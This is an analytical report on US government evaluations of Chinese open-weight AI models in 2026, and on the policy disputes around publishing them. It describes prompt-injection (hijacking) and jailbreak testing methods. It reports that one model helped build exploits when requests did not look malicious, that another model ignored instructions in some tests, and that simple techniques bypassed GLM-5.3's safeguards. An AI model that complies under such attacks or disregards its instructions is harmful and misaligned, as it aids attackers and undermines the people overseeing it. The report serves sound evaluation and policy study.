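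Publishing a finding that a model might leak classified information would be more dangerous for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model has learned classified information and might reveal it. If CAISI found such a leak in an OpenAI model, the company could block the relevant answers. Nobody could recall the weights of a Chinese open-weight model, and announcing the leak would show people where to find the information.

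Protecting test methods is a reason to keep the tasks secret, but not the scores. CAISI already publishes PortBench scores without the tasks. CAISI also runs the Chinese models' weights itself, so it can hide the tasks from their developers more easily than from American companies that host their own models. NIST's agreements allow testing in classified environments, which could hide the tasks from American companies too, but only if those companies cooperate.

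The best reason for secrecy is to conceal what US agencies can do, and it applies mainly to American models. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted the NSA to have "the most capable hacking tools", and an advanced American model may be one of them. If the NSA used Mythos to break into foreign networks, a report on which defences Mythos could defeat would help the owners of those networks protect them.

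CAISI's published tests of Chinese models reveal very little of this kind. For V4 Pro, it used mostly public benchmarks on cloud-based processors. But if US agencies found a backdoor in a Chinese model, announcing it would show the Chinese government what the agencies could detect and end any chance of watching how someone used it. Announcing it would also warn the businesses running the model. A ban on all public reports is a crude way to handle this dilemma, because it withholds mathematics scores as well as findings about backdoors.

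### Senator Budd's case for publication

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, on 26 June. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical for finding weaknesses in leading models and wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The headline of his press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), omitted that qualification.

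Budd's most concrete argument concerned businesses. He cited the September 2025 report on DeepSeek as research that helps developers and companies to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Most of the people who choose software for American companies have no security clearance, so a classified warning can't reach them. The government also can't rely on DeepSeek to fix the problem. With an American closed model, CAISI can often protect users by telling the developer privately. This makes the argument for publishing weaker, although customers would still benefit from an independent comparison before choosing a product.

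The argument would have been stronger if CAISI had kept testing models for hijacking and jailbreaking. Its evaluation of V4 Pro, which Budd also cited, left out both, so resuming publication would help businesses avoid unsafe models only if CAISI also resumed those tests, as it did in July.

Budd also valued the evaluations for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. That comparison is hard to publish without results for American models. The claim that V4 Pro was eight months behind depends on scores for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and other American models on the same tests. If CAISI could publish nothing about American models, it could report that V4 Pro solved 32% of the hacking puzzles, but not whether that was a good result. CAISI could instead keep results on unreleased models private and compare V4 Pro with American models already on the market, as it did in May.

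His remaining argument was that open findings help other researchers. Outsiders can use them to repeat CAISI's tests of Chinese models and check its work. For closed American models, the findings could give outsiders information they can't get themselves, since only a few testers see unreleased versions or versions without safeguards. Other channels, such as developers' own reports, can partly make up for a lack of published findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute, but none from CAISI.

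Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objected on principle that the administration was censoring the "public-facing work" of two civilian bodies, NIST and CAISI. The objection is fair for finished, unclassified reports on public models. But a civilian agency also has to keep some secrets, and American companies would be unlikely to give CAISI unreleased models if it published everything it learned.

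### The office's independence

The halt came less than seven weeks after CAISI lost a director, Collin Burns. The White House pushed him out partly because he had worked at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post story quoted by Slashdot (2026). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose Fall instead while Burns was still completing his paperwork and training. A recent Anthropic employee would have had a conflict of interest in judging the company's models. But Anthropic was also in a public fight with the administration, and if the Post is right, that fight helped determine who ran CAISI.

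Fall's departure is weaker evidence of interference. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, three days after the GLM-5.2 assessment came out. An official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall, but there is no public evidence that he left over the halt or the assessment. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but still had not done so in November.

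That month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared findings would be altered or muted to please the technology industry, while others hoped the connection would bring CAISI more money and prominence. In May, before the halt, CAISI had shown some independence by reporting that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on most of the tests.

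The White House can intervene so easily partly because no law sets out CAISI's duties. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in late June, would do so and raise the office's funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. Legal status would make CAISI harder to abolish or sideline, but it would protect the assessments of Chinese models only if the law also required CAISI to publish them, which its current list of duties does not.

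## GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

NIST released CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, 38 days after the Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had to stop publishing. CAISI's joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 followed in September.

Until May, CAISI mainly compared Chinese and American models across many fields. From July it focused on how well the Chinese models could hack and whether their safeguards stopped them from helping with harmful work. In the transitional GLM-5.2 report, CAISI kept most of the general tests from its V4 Pro evaluation, left out the cost comparison and brought back the hijacking and jailbreaking tests. The two later assessments covered only cyber capabilities.

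### A report with two dates

The cover of the GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, when CAISI finished the assessment. But the report's background on Z.ai gives the company's market value as of 17 July, which was $65 billion, up from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January. Someone must therefore have edited the report on the day NIST released it.

The edit may have changed only a share value, and there is no sign that anyone changed the findings. Nine days was long enough for officials outside CAISI to review the report, but that delay is also ordinary for a government document.

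### How capable GLM-5.2 was

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June. It was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Hacking had, by contrast, been among V4 Pro's weakest areas.

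The table gives some of the scores in per cent. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | no score | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
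| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, was new to CAISI's reports. It tests how well a model can write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. The model receives 41 known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can for each. There are 16 possible milestones, from causing a crash to taking full control, and the score is the share of available milestones that the model reaches. A model can therefore score 20% or 30% without completing an exploit.

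Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the held-out test of rewriting programs. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored too close together on that test to rank one above the other.

On 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivalling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in its abilities as an agent, at roughly half the cost. But in CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored a little over half as much as either model.

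For the mathematics tests, CAISI used the wording that Z.ai recommends for formatting answers. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on all three competitions with this wording, and 5–10% lower without it. The wording only tells the model how to lay out its answer and state its confidence, so a tester who left it out could lower the scores by that much without meaning to.

### Hijacking: a result in Z.ai's favour

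CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for hijacking with HijackEval, a private benchmark it built. The benchmark has four harmful tasks and plants the attacker's instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries or documents. For each combination, CAISI compared 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, chose the one that worked best against the model, and measured its success on a separate set. This imitates an attacker who can practise beforehand.

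None of these attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V3.1 had done much worse in 2025, although on a different benchmark.

Known attacks are a fairly weak test, because a developer can train a model to ignore them. CAISI therefore ran a second test with an automated system that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attack than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one harmful task and one place to insert the instructions, with five runs, which may be why CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust.

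The comparison between GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models is fair, because CAISI ran the weights of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 without added filters. It tested the closed American models with the filters that public users get, so the filters may partly explain those models' better results.

A finding that favours a Chinese developer makes the series more credible. It also weakens the general warning about "foreign AI" that Lutnick drew from the DeepSeek results. In July, NIST published the findings without a statement from him.

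### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 hacking requests that all had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. When the model did answer, that jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

However, GLM-5.2 never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, even though each could run to 300 messages. These tasks involve building working exploits but don't mention a victim or a crime. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

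Security staff also build exploits, to show that a flaw is real and needs fixing, and a model's refusals can get in their way. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. Stricter refusals in GLM-5.2 would have hindered Hugging Face. They would mainly have stopped unskilled attackers, because skilled ones can remove the refusals from a private copy.

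The biology results are less favourable to Z.ai. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI kept the questions private and measured only compliance and detail, so a detailed but wrong answer counts as much as one that would help someone make a weapon. As in the hijacking tests, the American models had their filters on.

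### Kimi K3, four days before the weights

When CAISI and AISI released their joint assessment on 23 July, Moonshot could still restrict access to Kimi K3. It planned to publish the weights by 27 July and would then lose that control. AISI had warned in its own July analysis that this loss is permanent.

A warning before 27 July could therefore still have led Moonshot to postpone releasing the weights or train the model to refuse more requests. It also gave the owners of computer networks four days' notice, which is very little time to repair a network but enough to decide which repairs to make first.

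NIST published results from two tests: ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. The exact ExploitBench scores in the table come from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
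| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model the two institutes had tested for hacking, but it was far behind the leading American models. The gap was widest at ExploitBench's highest milestone, arbitrary code execution, which means that the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 reached this milestone on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20.

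K3's failure on all 41 tasks rules out a success rate close to the American rate of nearly half, but it doesn't prove that K3 could never succeed. A model with a 7% chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in 20.

The size of the gap also depends on which American models are compared. The agencies used the most recent ones and did not name them. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Opus 4.8 38.1%, so K3 was only six to nine points behind two American models already on sale in June. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two publications, probably because of a difference in set-up, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, K3 was much closer to the American models of the spring than to those of July.

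In the simulated network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The ten attempts reached step 17 on average, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. Four closed models that were already public had completed the attack before K3, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

One success in ten attempts is too few to give a reliable success rate, but an attacker can keep rerunning a model that usually fails. If each attempt had a separate 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Those attempts would also be cheap, since AISI estimated that a run of the same maximum length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

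Repeated attempts would be much riskier in a real network, where each one gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a route to the goal. NIST therefore limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", and to cases where someone directs the model to attack and has already given it network access.

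The agencies also called the whole assessment preliminary. They said their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability had a larger margin of error than those for other models because it relied on ExploitBench alone, and that the way K3 was hosted for this early testing limited which tests they could run.

AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were released. NIST lists nothing between the joint assessment and the GLM-5.3 assessment, so CAISI does not seem to have published a fuller assessment of its own.

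K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. This mattered less than the model's ability, because K3 was about to become downloadable and users could then remove any refusals. The weak safeguards were more relevant to Moonshot's hosted service, where the company could still add filters.

### Two readings of the Kimi result

Shen presented the result as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. That reading was reasonable in July 2026, but it stopped holding three weeks later, when Z.ai launched a much stronger hacking model.

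The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, had accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so outputs collected from Fable would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few exploits. A model trained on them could do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench.

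The pattern fits this account, but the agencies' tests would have produced the same pattern if Moonshot had not trained K3 much on hacking. GLM-5.3 soon showed how much difference specific training can make.

### Z.ai holds back the weights

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. It gave early access to selected security partners. According to Baptista and Chen, it also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. An expert they quoted believed that no Chinese developer had previously given safety publicly as the reason for such a delay.

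Z.ai wrote on the GLM-5.3 download page that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. It called the ability emergent, meaning that it appeared without anyone aiming for it. But Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai would therefore have expected some improvement, though the size of it may have been a surprise.

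Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's score was more than double GLM-5.2's in either of CAISI's publications, and close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

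GLM-5.3 launched 59 days after GLM-5.2 with the same base model, and Z.ai attributed all the gains to further training. CAISI's July finding about GLM-5.2's hacking ability was accurate for the weights CAISI tested, but it gave little indication of how much further training could improve that ability.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with the lasting restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic put on their strongest hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that once it published the weights, it would have no control over how people used or modified the model.

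The delay could still have helped, because every flaw that maintainers fixed before the release was one fewer for attackers to find with the same model. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. But two weeks gives busy volunteers little time to fix a serious bug, and users then have to install the update.

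There is less evidence that the delay produced strong safeguards. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that closed models are safer, and it again compared bare weights with a protected service. Still, the success rates against GLM-5.3 are high for a model whose developer had just taken two weeks to improve its safeguards.

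### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, ahead of Kimi K3.

If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the assessment came out about three weeks after the weights, which was worse timing than for K3. CAISI had an obvious opportunity to test the model earlier, because Z.ai had announced the delay and let outside partners test it. It is not known whether CAISI asked for early access. A finding in August could have influenced the release, but by mid-September it could only help people deal with a model already in circulation.

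Other testers later reached similar conclusions:

- Barry ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.
- The security company Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.
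- Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found that the ability to develop exploits had more than doubled since the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

This agreement makes CAISI's finding hard to dismiss as American propaganda. It also means that, by the end of October, a reader could have learned roughly how capable GLM-5.3 was without relying on CAISI.

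### What defenders could not have found themselves

Companies could have run ExploitBench on the GLM models, since the test and the weights are public, but few would have done so. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so the weights alone need about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, the precision at which CAISI ran GLM-5.2. A company can rent machines with that much memory, but it also needs staff who can set up the test and interpret the results.

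Even companies with the money for this work could not have tested Mythos Preview, or American models with the system-level safeguards off, and they had no access to HijackEval. The hijacking results were probably the most useful part of the three assessments for an ordinary business. A company choosing an open-weight agent in July to handle its email had a specific reason to prefer GLM-5.2 to DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6, though it would still have needed other protection.

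Before Kimi K3's weights were due, defenders learned that the model could sometimes take over a small, poorly protected network by itself. They could have paid to use K3 through a service, but most companies could not have reproduced AISI's test network in a week. The practical lesson was to fix basic weaknesses first, because K3 had succeeded only against an easy target.

Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had published evaluations of GLM-5.2 by 25 June, more than three weeks before NIST released CAISI's. But CAISI was 12 days ahead of Anthropic on GLM-5.3 and, unlike Anthropic, does not compete with Z.ai.

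Some officials may have information that isn't in the public assessments. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and a separate classified annex.

### What attackers gained

CAISI gave attackers almost no practical help beyond the ranking of open-weight models. The only prompt it printed in the GLM-5.2 report is for formatting answers to mathematics problems. It published results for the 30 jailbreaks and 31 hijacking attacks, but not their wording.

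The finding that GLM-5.2 never refused exploit work looks more sensitive, but an attacker could have discovered it with a single request. An attacker could have tested Kimi K3 the same way, because it was already available through a service. The timing of the K3 finding added a small risk, because it publicized the lack of refusals while Moonshot could still have added them. But criminals who used the service would have exposed themselves to Moonshot, and they could expect to have their own copy within days.

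A state with its own experts could have learned little about the Chinese models from these publications. It would find the American scores more interesting, since CAISI had measured what the American models could do without their filters. In the K3 assessment, the agencies gave only an average for unnamed American models, so readers can't tell which one would be most worth stealing. However, CAISI had named the American models in the GLM-5.2 report a week earlier.

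### What the developers gained

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published no results for hacking, hijacking or safeguards. It could have tested all three itself, and may have done so privately, but it couldn't have run CAISI's private tests or compared its model with unfiltered American ones. Z.ai could learn from CAISI's report that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than its Chinese rivals and that its refusals in biology were weak by American standards.

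Four weeks after that report, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 with hacking scores, controls on access and a delay for the weights. The timing alone is weak evidence that CAISI's report prompted these steps, and Z.ai had enough reason to act without it. Z.ai gave the new model's ability as its reason, and its plan for trusted partners echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, according to Baptista and Chen.

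Moonshot learned how far K3 was behind the newest American models and which milestones it missed. It could have found out which milestones K3 reached by running ExploitBench itself, so the new information was the American models' results. A developer could use those results as a target for building a better hacking model or, if it wanted to release weights responsibly, as evidence that K3 had not yet reached the most dangerous level.

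The US government's statement that Z.ai's model was probably the most capable of its kind also gave the company publicity that its own tests could not have provided. This was useful because Z.ai was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai.

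## The security agencies' advisory and the House report with a classified annex

Nine days before CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing Z.ai and five other Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. In November, two House committees published a report, with a classified annex, on American companies' use of Chinese models. Both rely more on private or secret information than CAISI's assessments do. Anyone with enough hardware can download a model and repeat many of CAISI's tests, but they can't learn from the weights whose accounts supplied the training data or who visited the developer's offices.

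### Six companies and their methods

The advisory of 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), carries a marking that lets anyone share it. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Its subject is distillation, the training of a model on a stronger one's outputs. The agencies claim that since at least late 2024 the six companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, through millions of requests. By their account, a large campaign works roughly like this:

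1. The company gets access to an American model through a cloud provider, a service that hides its users' details, or a "transfer station", a grey-market reseller that gets around geographic blocks.
2. It saves money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.
3. Its software spreads the requests over several routes and switches to another when a provider blocks one.
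4. It collects the model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its answers, and checks their quality in case the provider has tampered with them.
5. It trains its own model on what it has collected.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* described the advisory as detailed enough to list which models each firm targeted. That detail could help an American company find similar traffic on its own systems, but it doesn't let an outsider confirm the accusation. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models and the skills copied, but give no account records, sample requests or count of the tokens each company took.

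Part of the DeepSeek list also can't be right as written. The agencies claim that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3. One of the 12 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then the period they give is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes the smaller version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run on its own machines without an account or a proxy. The accusation could still be true, but these problems are in the small part of it that a reader can check.

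The American AI companies could check much more from their own records. OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security. If the agencies relied on the same records, the advisory adds the agencies' endorsement but little independent evidence.

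Publishing account records would show distillers which of their accounts the companies had detected, which is a good reason to keep those records private. That reason hardly applies to a token count for each company or to a few old requests from accounts already closed.

The agencies' claim that the campaigns "likely" took place with the Chinese government's knowledge is even harder to check. In US intelligence assessments, "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they allowed a 20% to 45% chance that the government did not know.

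### What the agencies asked companies to do

The agencies addressed their three recommendations to American AI companies, not to businesses that use Chinese models. First, the companies should look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their maximum allowance. Second, they should subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers to make the collected data less useful. Third, they should share information with cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each of them.

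The second recommendation could hurt honest customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers. More than nine in ten flagged accounts would therefore belong to honest customers, who would receive worse answers and might not notice because the changes are subtle. Blocking accounts is cruder, but honest customers would notice the block and could complain.

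### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Some Chinese researchers describe distillation in their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review, published in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), found military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

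This evidence shows that the practice is common, but not that all six companies ran campaigns of the size the agencies allege. Only one of these papers, Alibaba's, comes from one of the six. Mahmood (2026) testified to the Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek's V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because so many web pages contain ChatGPT's answers that a model could pick up the name from them.

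The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. An anonymous US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work, also anonymous, disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

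The amount of data a company collects doesn't determine how much that data contributes to a model's ability. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. Ten billion tokens taken from American models would be less than 0.1% of that total. But a small amount of good data can matter greatly late in training. At 1,000 tokens each, ten billion tokens would be ten million examples, about 930 times as many as the Shanghai researchers used.

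A proper test would be to train two copies of one base model, one with the American outputs and one without, and compare the results. The developers could do this, but outsiders don't have the training data. Z.ai reportedly developed GLM-5.3's hacking ability through practice in controlled environments, which gives some support to the two people who disagreed with the official.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. But if DeepSeek had bought ten billion tokens at $15 per million, it would have paid $150,000, less than 3% of $5.6 million. The data could have been worth far more than that to DeepSeek, since producing similar data without an American model might have taken much more research and computing. DeepSeek had also stated that its figure covered only the final training run and excluded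 earlier research, so it was always a poor measure of the whole cost.

### "A standard technique"

In July, US Commerce officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual-property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way of developing AI and was open to acting against any actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. In April, China's embassy had called a White House memo with similar accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

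The Chinese officials were right that distillation is a standard technique. The agencies themselves called it "legitimate and useful", and according to Reuters it is not illegal. The agencies objected to the use of proxies and shared accounts to get around the companies' terms, which the officials' defense doesn't address. Some press accounts blurred the distinction. CyberScoop wrote that the government was accusing Chinese companies of distilling models "illegally", and Defense One blamed China itself in the headline of *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

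By August, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and others had called such accusations ironic because Anthropic trained its own models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This is a fair objection to calling distillation theft while treating the collection of web text as normal. But it has no bearing on whether the six companies used false accounts, and a website that anyone can read differs from a service whose customers accept terms of use.

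### The House investigation

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP, published their joint report on 20 November. They began in April by writing to Airbnb and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, and later extended their inquiry to the delivery company DoorDash. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the two committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the companies. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed-door meetings with agencies, businesses and academics.

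These methods are better for finding out why a company chose a Chinese model than for measuring how many companies have done so. The committees also started with firm views. In their April letter to Anysphere, quoted by MeriTalk, the chairmen were already warning that American software would "come to depend on" models shaped by Beijing's objectives. House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) had also given distillation as a reason for the inquiry. Both concerns came back in November as findings. In outline, the five findings are:

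1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of the use is hard to track.
2. Companies adopt the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and the US has no competitive open-weight alternative.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the data.
4. China releases open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and has begun to profit from it.
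5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

Readers can check the first two fairly well without the committees' private documents. Airbnb's chief executive has spoken about using Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, Cursor has acknowledged building its Composer 2 model on Kimi, and Coinbase's chief executive wrote that his company had halved its AI spending by moving more staff to Kimi and GLM, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese models had handled a record 58% of the tokens American firms processed on OpenRouter. That figure probably overstates their share of all business use, because many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

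Finding 3 has less independent support than it may seem to, because the committees drew on the September advisory. Treating their report as confirmation of the agencies' claims may mean counting the same evidence twice.

For Finding 4, the chairmen quoted a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quoted researchers at a state academy who described the approach as "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The directive shows that the government wants influence abroad. The researchers' phrase is their description of the policy and doesn't establish why Moonshot or Z.ai released a particular model. New public licences that make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements are better evidence of a move towards profit. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), went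 further than the finding, with a headline about getting American companies "addicted".

The chairmen also wrote that Chinese models no longer stay "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their example was GLM-5.3, which NIST had ranked first among open-weight models for hacking. Anthropic had compared it with its own Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, and Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

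### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen compared Chinese AI models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen also cited drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police departments, farmers and utilities had adopted widely before the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

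The comparison is most useful as a warning about delay, because a company that builds many products on Kimi may find it expensive to switch later, as the carriers did. The chairmen argued that a model is even harder to deal with than equipment because developers can modify it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. While inspectors can find a radio on a tower, a company may not know which model its software supplier uses.

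In other ways, a model is easier to deal with than network equipment. Replacing it requires no work on towers, and a company can keep the old model running alongside the new one while it checks the results. A downloaded model can also run without any contact with its developer, while network equipment needs maintenance and updates from its manufacturer. The chairmen estimated that replacing derived models could take months of work, which would still be much faster than the years it took to remove the equipment.

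### Visits to Zhipu

Annex A of the House report concerns Zhipu, as the committees call Z.ai, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. According to the summary in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits could have been for anything from asking about office software to arranging an attack.

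An October 2024 procurement notice requested Zhipu's GLM models for use on a military office network. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" at a cyber training facility. Both notices are only requests to buy, and the committees cited no real operation that relied on DeepSeek.

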